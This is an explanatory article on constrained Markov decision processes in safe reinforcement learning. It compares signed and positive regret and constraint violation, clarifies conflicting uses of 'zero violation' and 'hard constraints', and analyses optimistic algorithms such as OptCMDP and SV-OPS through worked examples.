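# Regret and constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning: what sublinear bounds on both can and cannot guarantee

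## Learning to act under an expected-cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep some other quantity, such as energy use or the frequency of collisions, below a stated limit. Researchers judge such a learner by two running totals. Regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that obeys the limit, and violation is the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Many papers prove that particular algorithms keep both totals small, even when the learner starts knowing almost nothing about its environment.

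Nearly all of that theory uses one model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, though parts of the mathematics are older. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use the CMDP as their formal setting.

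### The model and a two-action example

A CMDP has S states and A actions. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state. At every step it observes the current state and picks an action, then receives a reward, incurs a cost (both between 0 and 1) and moves to a new state. The probabilities of moving to each state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to.

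A policy π is a rule that fixes, for each step and each state, the probability of choosing each action. Let R(π) stand for the expected total reward of one episode under π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. With a threshold α, the problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α.

The policy that solves this problem is the optimal constrained policy, and regret is measured against it. If there are m constraints, each has its own cost and threshold, and the policy has to satisfy all of them. Some papers minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and some replace the fixed horizon H with an infinite horizon and discounting, so that later steps count for less.

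The expected cost C(π) is an average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's own choices, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have episodes whose cost exceeds α. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor in which the cost is high whenever the temperature enters an unsafe zone. The constraint limits the average cost over many runs, but an individual run can still overheat.

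The smallest interesting CMDP has one state, one step per episode and two actions. "Slow" has reward 0.2 and cost 0, "fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, and the threshold is 0.25. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of playing fast, and

R = 0.2(1 − p) + p = 0.2 + 0.8p, C = p.

The constraint requires p ≤ 0.25. Reward rises with p, so the optimal constrained policy plays fast with probability 0.25 and earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 per episode. This policy is feasible even though one episode in four, on average, incurs a cost of 1, which is four times the threshold.

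### Occupancy measures and the linear program

In the slow/fast example, reward and cost are linear functions of the policy's action probabilities. With two or more steps, they usually are not. Suppose the learner incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes a risk at both step one and step two, and that a policy takes those risks with probabilities p and p′. The expected cost is then p × p′. A policy that always takes one risk and never the other has zero expected cost, whichever risk it takes. But averaging the action probabilities of these two safe policies gives a policy that takes each risk half the time, and its expected cost of 0.25 may exceed the limit. Problems that are nonconvex in this way are in general hard to solve.

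Using a policy's occupancy measure as the variable, instead of the policy itself, removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure is a table whose entry q(h, s, a) is the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Expected totals are linear in this table (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*). R(π) is the sum over all entries of q(h, s, a) times the reward of that entry, and C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards.

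Only some tables correspond to a policy. The entries have to be non-negative, and those for step one have to agree with the starting state. For every later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it:

Σₐ q(h+1, s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) q(h, s, a),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from s to s′ after action a (it may also vary with the step). All of these conditions are linear, and so is the cost constraint. When the environment is known, then, finding the optimal constrained policy is a linear program with S × A × H unknowns, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The solution yields the policy directly, since the probability of action a in state s at step h is q(h, s, a) divided by the sum of q(h, s, b) over all actions b. In states that the policy never reaches the division fails, but any choice will do there.

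In the slow/fast example, the program maximises 0.2q(slow) + q(fast) subject to q(slow) + q(fast) = 1 and q(fast) ≤ 0.25.

The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. It describes a learner who tosses a coin before the episode and follows one of the two policies throughout. In the two-risk example, the coin toss keeps the expected cost at zero because the learner never takes both risks in one episode. The set of occupancy measures is convex, and most of the theory relies on this fact.

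### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a cost constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and a learner who knows the environment can find it by working backwards from the last step. A deterministic policy is optimal because the linear program's objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, prove that these corners correspond one-to-one to deterministic policies, once choices in unreachable states are fixed by convention. A cost constraint cuts through the set and creates new corners where it crosses an edge, and a point on an edge is a mixture of two deterministic policies. In slow/fast, the whole set is one edge from "always slow" to "always fast", and the constraint cuts it a quarter of the way along.

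Acting optimally requires little randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves, for the discounted version of the model, that with m constraints some optimal policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic policy would. With a single constraint, such a policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state and acts deterministically everywhere else.

Forbidding even this randomisation can greatly reduce reward. The only feasible deterministic policy in slow/fast is "always slow", which earns 0.2, half the optimum. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy, and that checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The post acknowledges that designers still have reasons to avoid randomised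 policies, because a random decision is hard to explain or answer for, for instance in an autonomous car.

Another example in the same post shows that, under an expected-cost limit, the best action in one state can depend on how often the learner might have started in another. A learner starts in either a left or a right state. The right state earns credit towards the constraint, and moving from left to right uses credit but earns reward. If the two starts are equally likely, the optimal policy always moves right from the left state, because the constraint applies to the average over all possible episodes and credit from right-hand starts offsets the credit used. If every episode starts on the left, the optimal policy never moves. This cannot happen in an unconstrained problem, where one policy can be optimal from every state at once, a fact closely tied to Bellman's principle of optimality.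 *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that under constraints on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, and that constraints on the path actually taken avoid the problem.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares an averaged constraint with one that every action must satisfy at every step. Under the averaged constraint, mixing a high-reward action that breaks the limit with a safe one can be strictly better than any single action. Under the per-step constraint, the high-reward action is unavailable, so mixing loses this advantage. In the slow/fast example, only slow would remain.

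### The Slater margin and the price of cost

How difficult a constraint is to learn under depends on how much room it leaves. The Slater margin, written ρ (rho), is the largest slack by which any policy can satisfy all the constraints at once:

ρ = max over π of min over i of (αᵢ − Cᵢ(π)).

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Slater's condition is the requirement that ρ be positive. In slow/fast, "always slow" has the lowest expected cost of any policy, 0, so ρ = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. With several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them with slack, so ρ can be zero even when each constraint alone would be easy to satisfy with slack. The margin ρ is a property of the environment that the learner usually does not know. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo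 and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes ρ from d, the margin of a safe baseline policy that some learners have from the start. The margin d can never exceed ρ.

Another way to handle the constraint is to charge for cost. Let λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, be the price of one unit of cost, and define the Lagrangian as

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − α).

For any fixed λ ≥ 0, maximising L is an ordinary unconstrained problem in which each action's reward is reduced by λ times its cost. The maximum is an upper bound on the optimal constrained reward, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ α, which makes the second term of L nonnegative. The optimal multiplier is the λ that gives the lowest upper bound.

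In the slow/fast example, the Lagrangian is L = 0.2 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.25). The best response is p = 1 when λ is below 0.8, with value 1 − 0.75λ, and p = 0 when λ is above 0.8, with value 0.2 + 0.25λ. This upper bound falls until λ = 0.8 and rises afterwards, so the optimal multiplier is 0.8. The bound there is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which equals the reward of the optimal constrained policy.

This agreement is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for constrained problems with bounded rewards that meet Slater's condition. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy that satisfies the correspondingly mixed threshold and earns the mixed reward, so the best reward at that intermediate threshold is at least as high. The best reward is therefore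 a concave function of the threshold, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the duality gap is zero. The mixing step needs randomised policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) has to use a different argument, because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set.

The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the cost threshold. In the slow/fast example, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.26 increases the best reward from 0.4 to 0.408, a rate of 0.8 units of reward per unit of permitted cost.

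A narrow margin can make the price high. In reward terms, the bound that Efroni and colleagues use puts the optimal multiplier at no more than

(optimal reward − reward of a strictly safe policy) / (slack of that policy).

With "always slow" as the safe policy, this bound is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.25 = 0.8, which matches the multiplier exactly. Since no policy can earn more than H in an episode, the multiplier is also at most H/ρ. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) relies on this looser bound, which is 4 in the slow/fast example.

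Knowing the correct multiplier λ is not enough to determine the optimal policy. At λ = 0.8, fast earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after the cost penalty, the same as slow, so every value of p maximises the Lagrangian. This includes "always fast", which incurs four times the permitted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this point to argue against the idea that a designer could fold the constraint into a single reward with the correct conversion factor and give that reward to an ordinary learner. Such a learner may well return a deterministic policy, and in problems like this one no deterministic policy is optimal.

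### What the learner has to find out

All of these calculations assume a known environment. In this field, the learner is given the states, actions, horizon H and thresholds, but not the transition probabilities, average rewards or average costs. It chooses a policy before each episode based on earlier episodes, and in the setting that Stradi and colleagues study, it observes rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits.

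So the learner has to explore. If it always plays slow, it will respect the limit, but it will give up 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 of reward in every episode and never discover the average cost of fast. That cost might be only 0.2, in which case the learner could play fast every time and earn 1. It can tell the two cases apart only by playing fast, and a few trials may not be enough, since an action with an average cost of 0.2 might incur a cost of 1 in one episode out of five and nothing in the rest. Meanwhile, the learner cannot be sure that the policy it is using to explore is within the limit. In larger problems, some states are also many steps away, and the learner must first work out how to reach them.

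Theorists measure the effect of this ignorance by how fast regret and violation grow with T. A total is O(√T) if it is at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) if it is at least some positive constant times √T. The tilde in Õ(√T) means that the expression also omits logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly and can involve S, A, H, T and 1/δ. Here δ is a failure probability chosen in advance, and a high-probability bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A bound written only as Õ(√T) often also omits factors that depend on S, A, H and the margins, to show only how it grows with the number of episodes.

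A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so its average per episode tends to zero. The regret of "always slow" is 0.2T, which is linear. A total equal to √T would reach 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01, and 1,000 after a million, an average of 0.001. Big-O notation omits a constant factor that can matter a great deal at realistic values of T. With a constant of 50, the total after 10,000 episodes would be 5,000, or half a unit per episode, which is more than the optimal policy earns in slow/fast.

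## Regret and constraint violation, signed and positive

Let πₜ be the policy that a learner plays in episode t, and π* the optimal constrained policy. In that episode the learner gives up R(π*) − R(πₜ) of expected reward and exceeds the limit on constraint i by Cᵢ(πₜ) − αᵢ. Regret is the total of the first difference over T episodes, and violation is the total of the second. Either difference can be negative, because the learner may earn more than π* or stay below the limit. Papers differ on whether to include negative terms in the totals.

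### Four totals

Efroni and colleagues set out both conventions in 2020. The signed totals keep the negative terms:

signed regret = Σₜ (R(π*) − R(πₜ)),

signed violation = maxᵢ Σₜ (Cᵢ(πₜ) − αᵢ).

The positive totals replace every negative term with zero before adding. With [x]⁺ for the larger of x and 0,

positive regret = Σₜ [R(π*) − R(πₜ)]⁺,

positive violation = maxᵢ Σₜ [Cᵢ(πₜ) − αᵢ]⁺.

Efroni and colleagues write these quantities for a learner that minimises a loss, which only reverses the sign of the reward terms. Müller and colleagues call the signed totals "weak" and the positive ones "strong". All four totals vary from run to run because the learner chooses its policies using random data, so most guarantees are high-probability bounds.

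With several constraints, the maximum counts only the constraint with the largest total. Suppose a learner breaks one constraint by 0.1 in odd-numbered episodes and another by 0.1 in even-numbered ones. Its positive violation after 10,000 episodes is 500, although it broke a constraint by 0.1 in every episode. The maximum understates the total excess across all m constraints by at most a factor of m.

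A positive total is never smaller than the corresponding signed total, so a bound on positive violation also bounds signed violation. The converse fails because, in a signed total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellation".

It matters whether the positive part is taken inside or outside the sum. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) takes it outside, adding up the signed terms for a single constraint and replacing the total with zero if it is negative, so episodes can still offset each other.

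### Regret below zero

In unconstrained reinforcement learning no policy can beat the benchmark, so regret never falls. Under a constraint, a learner can beat the benchmark by exceeding the limit that the benchmark has to respect. The slow/fast example shows why regret and violation mean little separately. "Always fast" earns 1 per episode, while the optimal constrained policy earns 0.4. After 10,000 episodes, its signed regret is −6,000, which looks better than optimal, but its violation is 7,500. "Always slow" has a signed violation of −2,500, which looks ideal, but its regret is 2,000.

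Experiments with a simulated building show the same effect. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study constrained contextual bandits, one-step problems in which the learner sees some information before it acts. Here it sees a weather forecast each day and picks one of eight thermostat schedules. The aim is to use little energy while keeping average discomfort to at most 10 kelvin-hours a day outside the range 21–25.5 °C. Their algorithm penalises discomfort by a multiplier. When they capped the multiplier at 0.1, below its optimal value of 0.31, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day. Energy use, on a normalised scale, was 0.057, compared with 0.099 for the best policy that met the limit, so regret was negative only because the learner violated the constraint.

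Checking both signed totals is still not enough to rule out repeated violations. Suppose a learner, called "one-in-four" here, repeats a cycle of three slow episodes followed by one in which it plays fast with certainty. Each fast episode earns 0.6 more than the benchmark and exceeds the threshold by 0.75. Each slow episode earns 0.2 less than the benchmark and stays 0.25 below the threshold. Signed regret and signed violation therefore both sum to zero over each cycle.

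| Learner, T = 10,000 | Signed regret | Positive regret | Signed violation | Positive violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimal constrained policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always slow | 2,000 | 2,000 | −2,500 | 0 |
| One-in-four | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,875 |
| Always fast | −6,000 | 0 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

The signed totals do not distinguish one-in-four from the optimal policy, but one-in-four's positive violation grows linearly in T, at 0.1875 per episode.

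Efroni and colleagues prove their signed bounds for every number of episodes up to T, which rules out some forms of offsetting. A learner that played slow for the first 7,500 episodes and fast for the last 2,500 would also end with both signed totals at 0, but its signed regret would have reached 1,500 after the slow episodes. If the fast episodes came first, signed violation would have peaked at 1,875. A sufficiently small bound that holds throughout the run excludes both learners but not one-in-four, whose signed regret never exceeds 0.6 and whose signed violation never exceeds 0.

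The optimal policy plays fast about as often as one-in-four does. Its positive violation is 0 only because it randomises in every episode and all four totals are calculated from expected cost.

### Positive regret is limited by signed regret and positive violation

The Lagrange multiplier gives a link between the measures. Take a single constraint and let λ* be the optimal multiplier. By strong duality, the largest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is R(π*), so every policy π satisfies

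R(π) − λ*(C(π) − α) ≤ R(π*).

Rearranging gives

R(π) − R(π*) ≤ λ*(C(π) − α) ≤ λ*[C(π) − α]⁺.

A policy can out-earn the benchmark only by exceeding the limit, and by at most λ* for each unit of excess.

Now write xₜ = R(π*) − R(πₜ) for the regret in episode t. Any number satisfies [x]⁺ = x + [−x]⁺. The term [−xₜ]⁺ is the amount by which the learner out-earns the benchmark, which is at most λ*[C(πₜ) − α]⁺. Adding up over all episodes,

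positive regret ≤ signed regret + λ* × positive violation.

Pandit and colleagues prove a version of this for their bandit problem. They replace λ* with 1/ρ, the bound H/ρ for one-step problems.

For one-in-four the right-hand side is 0 + 0.8 × 1,875 = 1,500, which equals its positive regret. For "always fast" it is −6,000 + 0.8 × 7,500 = 0, which also equals its positive regret. The two sides agree for every learner in slow/fast because every policy there maximises the Lagrangian at λ* = 0.8. The version with 1/ρ = 4 is much looser and allows one-in-four a positive regret of 7,500.

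The inequality is also loose when a learner breaks the constraint without gaining anything. If we add a third action, "reckless", with reward 0.2 and cost 1, a learner that always plays it has signed and positive regret both equal to 2,000 and a violation of 7,500, so the right-hand side is 8,000.

With several constraints the same argument works if the sum of their optimal multipliers replaces λ*. That sum, too, is at most H/ρ.

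A learner with sublinear signed regret and sublinear positive violation therefore also has sublinear positive regret, though a narrow Slater margin can make the constant in the bound large. If no policy it plays exceeds the limit, its signed and positive regret are equal. The choice between signed and positive totals thus matters more for violation than for regret. Müller and colleagues suggest that practitioners might use positive violation with signed regret, although this relaxation did not improve their own theoretical results.

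No such inequality bounds violation in terms of regret, because "always fast" has zero positive regret and the largest possible violation. Adding up the first half of the inequality above, without taking positive parts, shows that signed regret is at least −λ* times signed violation. So if signed regret is far below zero, the learner must have broken the constraint by a large total amount.

### When one episode can make up for another

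If the cost is money and the threshold is one day's share of an annual budget, offsetting is legitimate. A company that underspends on Monday can spend the difference on Tuesday, and its signed violation over the year equals its overspend at the end of the year. Positive violation would count Tuesday's excess as a breach even though Monday's savings covered it. The same applies to an energy allowance if unused energy carries over.

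Even with money, the order of spending can matter. Stradi and colleagues mention bidding agents in advertising auctions, which must not use up their budgets. An agent that overspends in the first week may have nothing left to bid with in the second, so it cannot compensate. A separate group of models covers this case by stopping the learner when the budget runs out. Efroni and colleagues note that their setting has no such budget, and the learner continues however far it has exceeded the limit.

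Offsetting usually makes no sense for physical harm. Stradi and colleagues note that avoiding a collision does not "repair" an earlier crash, and Müller and colleagues make the same argument about driving a vehicle into a wall and then driving too cautiously in the next episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds the examples of power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Positive violation comes close to measuring stress that builds up in proportion to the excess, but one severe breach can kill a patient while adding very little to the total.

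The signed convention has roots in online convex optimisation, in which a learner picks a point in each round and suffers a convex loss. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) relaxed the constraints so that they had to hold only on average over all rounds. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that strictly feasible rounds could then cancel violations. They proposed summing the squared positive parts of the constraint values instead, which prevents cancellation and penalises large violations heavily.

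Small violations, on the other hand, almost disappear when squared. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds adds 100 to positive violation but only 1 to the sum of squares. More generally, a sum of squares of order √T allows positive violation of order T^(3/4). *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) uses the unsquared total and notes that it is the stricter measure when the constraint functions are bounded. The paper also argues that guarantees on signed violation suit only applications whose constraints are cumulative.

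Positive violation prevents offsetting between episodes, but not within the average that defines C(π). In the thermostat problem, a policy can exceed the limit on cold days and stay below it on mild ones without adding to positive violation. Pandit and colleagues also analyse a stricter version in which the expected cost must meet the limit for every forecast. This requires a safe choice for each forecast, which in control problems is often a known fallback controller.

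### "Zero violation" and "hard constraints"

The same name can refer to different guarantees. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove "zero constraint violation" for the Triple-Q algorithm. They mean that signed violation is at most 0 once T is large enough, so some episodes may exceed the limit if others make up for them. In slow/fast, "large enough" means more than 10⁴⁰ episodes. Liu and colleagues use the same phrase for a much stronger guarantee, that with high probability no policy the learner plays ever exceeds the expected-cost limit. Their "bounded" violation, by contrast, is a signed total that stays below a constant.

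This can mislead specialists too. Zuo and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues among the works whose zero or near-constant violation guarantees "vanish" when only positive violations are summed. That is fair for Liu and colleagues' bounded-violation algorithm, whose proof lets negative violations offset positive ones, but wrong for their zero-violation algorithm, which has zero positive violation whenever its guarantee holds.

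"Hard" is just as ambiguous. Stradi and colleagues observe that the literature uses "hard constraints" for three different guarantees, and they prove results for each. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation" for the total that Efroni and colleagues define as positive violation. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) instead imposes a limit on every step, whatever the random outcome, and gives blackouts, crashes and damaged robots as examples of the harm to be avoided. Even the optimal constrained policy in the slow/fast example would count as unsafe under such a limit.

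| Source | Phrase | Meaning | Does one-in-four qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | zero constraint violation | Signed violation is at most 0 for large T | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | zero constraint violation | Every policy played meets the expected-cost limit, with high probability | No |
| Liu and colleagues | bounded constraint violation | Signed violation stays below a constant | Yes |
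| Stradi and colleagues | hard constraints | Positive violation is sublinear, or constant, or zero because every policy meets the limit | No, under any of the three |
| Zuo and Stradi | hard constraints | Every policy played meets the expected-cost limit, with high probability | No |
| *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | hard constraint violation | Positive violation | Its total is 1,875 |
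| Shi and colleagues | instantaneous hard constraints | Every step meets the limit, whatever the random outcome | No |

The word "cumulative" is also ambiguous. Efroni and colleagues use it for the signed total, whereas *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Distributed Online Constrained Convex Optimization* (2021) calls the signed total "constraint violation" and uses "cumulative constraint violation" for the stricter total. Comparing two papers safely requires checking their formulas to see whether the positive part is inside the sum, and whether the cost inside it is that of a policy or of a single step.

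## How optimistic learning keeps both measures near the square root of T

A learner can keep both positive regret and positive violation to Õ(√T) by planning each episode as though the environment were the most favourable one consistent with its data. This principle, called optimism, already guided exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning before Efroni and colleagues applied it to CMDPs. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, adapts UCRL2, an earlier method for unconstrained problems.

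### What OptCMDP does in each episode

OptCMDP starts with no data and repeats the same four steps before and during every episode.

1. It counts visits. For each step h, state s and action a, the count n(h, s, a) is the number of past episodes in which the learner took action a in state s at step h.
2. It averages the rewards and costs observed at each such entry, records how often each next state followed, and puts a confidence interval around every average.
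3. It considers every CMDP whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities all lie inside these intervals. Among them it looks for the CMDP and the policy that together give the highest reward while meeting the cost limit in that CMDP.
4. It plays the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new observations to its data.

The intervals narrow as the count n grows. The interval for an average reward or cost extends √(L/n) on either side of the observed average, where L = 2 ln(6SAH(m+1)T/δ) and m is the number of constraints. The interval for the probability of moving to a particular next state has a half-width of order √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where p̂ is the observed frequency of that move.

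The search in step 3 sounds vast, but most of it is trivial. The most favourable reward is always the top of its interval and the most favourable cost the bottom, which leaves only the transition probabilities to choose. These cause a difficulty, because the linear program for a known CMDP multiplies transition probabilities by occupancy measures, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Efroni and colleagues get around this with a larger table, z(h, s, a, s′), the probability of taking action a in state s at step h and then landing in s′. If w is the half-width of the interval for that transition, the upper end of the interval becomes the condition

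z(h, s, a, s′) ≤ (p̂ + w) × Σ_y z(h, s, a, y),

which is linear in z, and the lower end works the same way. The price is size. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the program has S²AH = 2,000,000 unknowns, where the program for a known CMDP has SAH = 20,000.

A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, uses the smaller program again. It treats the observed transition frequencies as exact and accounts for their uncertainty by raising rewards and lowering costs further. Its bounds grow with T in the same way, but they include a much larger term, of order S²AH⁴(NH + S), that does not depend on T except through logarithms. N is the largest number of next states that any one action can lead to.

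### Why both positive totals are of order √T

The proof assumes that every interval contains the true value throughout the run. The widths above ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ. If any interval misses the true value at some point, the theorem does not bound regret or constraint violation.

Under this supposition the optimal constrained policy π* never drops out of the search. The true transition probabilities are among those the learner considers. With those probabilities and with costs at the bottom of their intervals, the estimated cost of π* is at most its true cost, which is at most α. So π* always looks feasible. Its estimated reward is also at least its true reward, because rewards sit at the top of their intervals. The learner picks the best candidate it can find, so the reward it plans for in episode t, written R̃ₜ, is at least R(π*). The cost it plans for, C̃ₜ, is at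 most α, because the linear program enforces the limit. Hence

R(π*) − R(πₜ) ≤ R̃ₜ − R(πₜ),

C(πₜ) − α ≤ C(πₜ) − C̃ₜ.

The right-hand sides no longer contain π* or α. Each is the difference between the learner's estimate for πₜ and the true average for πₜ, so each is purely estimation error. The learner can therefore lose a lot of reward or far exceed the limit only if its estimates for its own policy are far off.

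Both inequalities hold in every episode separately, so the loss or excess in an episode is at most the size of that episode's own error. The argument therefore still works when only the positive parts are summed, because it doesn't rely on good episodes offsetting bad ones. This is why OptCMDP has bounds on the positive totals, whereas the Lagrangian algorithms in the same paper have bounds only on the signed totals.

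The gap between the planned and the true reward of πₜ is a sum over the steps of the episode, and each step contributes two errors. The error in the immediate reward is of order 1/√n. The errors in the transition probabilities add up to order √(N/n) over the possible next states, and each is weighted by the reward still to come, which is at most H. The transition errors therefore contribute order H√(N/n) and dominate. The same calculation works for costs.

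Consider one entry (h, s, a) of the table. Leaving constants aside, the first visit contributes an error of 1, the second 1/√2, the third 1/√3, and so on. After n visits the sum is at most 2√n. There are SAH entries, and T episodes of H steps supply HT visits in all. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, T/(SA) to each entry, which gives at most

2 × SAH × √(T/(SA)) = 2H√(SAT).

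Multiplying by H√N gives H²√(NSAT), so positive regret and positive violation are both

Õ(√(NSAH⁴T)),

plus terms that grow only logarithmically with T. The bound holds at every point of the run as well as at the end.

The argument works because the learner gathers data in the states where its errors matter. If the plan relies on a mistaken estimate for some state, the policy visits that state and the estimate improves. Errors about states the policy never visits add to neither regret nor constraint violation.

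### What the bound depends on

Efroni and colleagues write K for the number of episodes and I for the number of constraints. They print the leading term without the factor A, although the lemma they derive it from contains A. N can be far smaller than S, for instance when a robot can move only to neighbouring positions. If any state can follow any action, N equals S and the bound becomes H²S√(AT). The number of constraints affects the bound only through the logarithm.

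Efroni and colleagues use ρ for an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier, not for the Slater margin, which can confuse readers comparing papers. This ρ appears only in their results for Lagrangian algorithms. OptCMDP's bound does not depend on the Slater margin. The algorithm needs a feasible policy to exist, but that policy need not have any slack. A learner that is allowed violations of order √T can therefore handle problems in which every feasible policy meets the constraint limit exactly.

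### Violation by design

The optimism that keeps π* in the search also lets in policies that break the constraint. The cost interval of an untried action reaches down to 0, so the learner plans as if the action had a cost of 0 and will choose it if the possible reward is high enough. It stops only when the data have raised the lower end of the interval. Zuo and Stradi make the same point about later algorithms that draw policies from an optimistic set.

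The slow/fast example shows how long this can take. Suppose the learner knows that the reward is 0.2 for slow and 1 for fast, but does not know that the costs are 0 and 1. Let T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes L about 30.8. The calculation below replaces any negative lower end with 0, since costs cannot be negative. This makes the learner slightly more careful than the original algorithm.

After n plays of fast, each with a cost of 1, the lower end of the interval for its average cost is c = 1 − √(30.8/n). For slow, the lower end stays at 0. The linear program then maximises 0.2 + 0.8p subject to p × c ≤ 0.25, where p is the probability of playing fast. The learner therefore plays fast with probability 0.25/c, or with certainty if c is 0.25 or less.

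| Plays of fast so far | Episodes so far (approximate) | Lowest cost allowed for fast | Next probability of fast | Excess over the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 54 | 54 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.445 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| 1,000 | 2,760 | 0.825 | 0.303 | 0.053 |
| 3,000 | 9,730 | 0.899 | 0.278 | 0.028 |

After 30 plays of fast, all at the maximum cost, the learner still plans as if fast might cost nothing. It plays fast in each of the first 55 episodes, which adds about 41 to its violation. The confidence intervals are this wide because they have to hold for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1, and for all counts and episodes at once.

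From then on the probability of playing fast falls towards 0.25 but never reaches it. The interval never closes completely, so its lower end stays below 1 and the learner exceeds the limit in all 10,000 episodes. By the end it has played fast about 3,070 times, while the limit permits an average of 2,500, so its positive violation is about 570. The proof gives a similar figure, since adding up √(30.8/n) over 3,070 plays gives at most 2√(30.8 × 3,070), or about 615.

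With a million episodes, and L recalculated for that number, the violation is about 6,350. Running 100 times as many episodes therefore multiplies the violation by 11, close to the factor of 10 that √T alone would give. The average excess per episode drops from 0.057 to 0.006.

Since p is never below 0.25, the learner gets more reward than the optimal constrained policy in every episode, so its positive regret is 0 and its signed regret is about −460. Optimism reduces reward in problems where the untried actions turn out to be poor, but here every mistake adds to the constraint violation instead.

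### Losses that change from episode to episode

OptCMDP assumes that rewards come from a fixed distribution, so past averages predict future ones. Stradi and colleagues instead let an adversary choose new losses for every episode (they minimise losses rather than maximise rewards), while the constraint costs still come from a fixed, unknown distribution. The learner still observes losses and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits (bandit feedback). The benchmark is the single feasible policy that, in hindsight, has the lowest total loss over all T episodes.

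An existing algorithm for adversarial losses without constraints would keep regret sublinear here, but its constraint violation could grow linearly. Exploring at random until the feasible policies are clear would keep violation sublinear but make regret linear. Stradi and colleagues propose Sublinear Violation Optimistic Policy Search (SV-OPS), which avoids both problems. It keeps OptCMDP's optimistic treatment of costs and transitions but replaces the planning step with small policy changes, because an adversary could exploit a learner that jumped to whatever did best in the past.

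After each episode, SV-OPS first estimates the loss of every state-action pair. A visited pair gets its observed loss divided by u + γ, where u is the highest probability of visiting the pair that is consistent with the data and γ is a small constant. An unvisited pair gets 0. Dividing by the true probability would make the estimates right on average. For example, if the learner visits a pair in one episode out of ten and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate would be 0.5/0.1 = 5 on those visits and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. Because u tends to overstate the true probability, and γ adds to it, the estimates tend to be too low, which is again optimistic.

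The algorithm then multiplies each entry of its current occupancy measure by e^(−η × estimated loss), with a small step size η, so that entries with high losses shrink. The result may violate the constraint or be impossible in any environment. SV-OPS therefore replaces it with the closest occupancy measure, in relative entropy, that is consistent with the transition intervals and satisfies the constraint when each cost is at the lower end of its interval.

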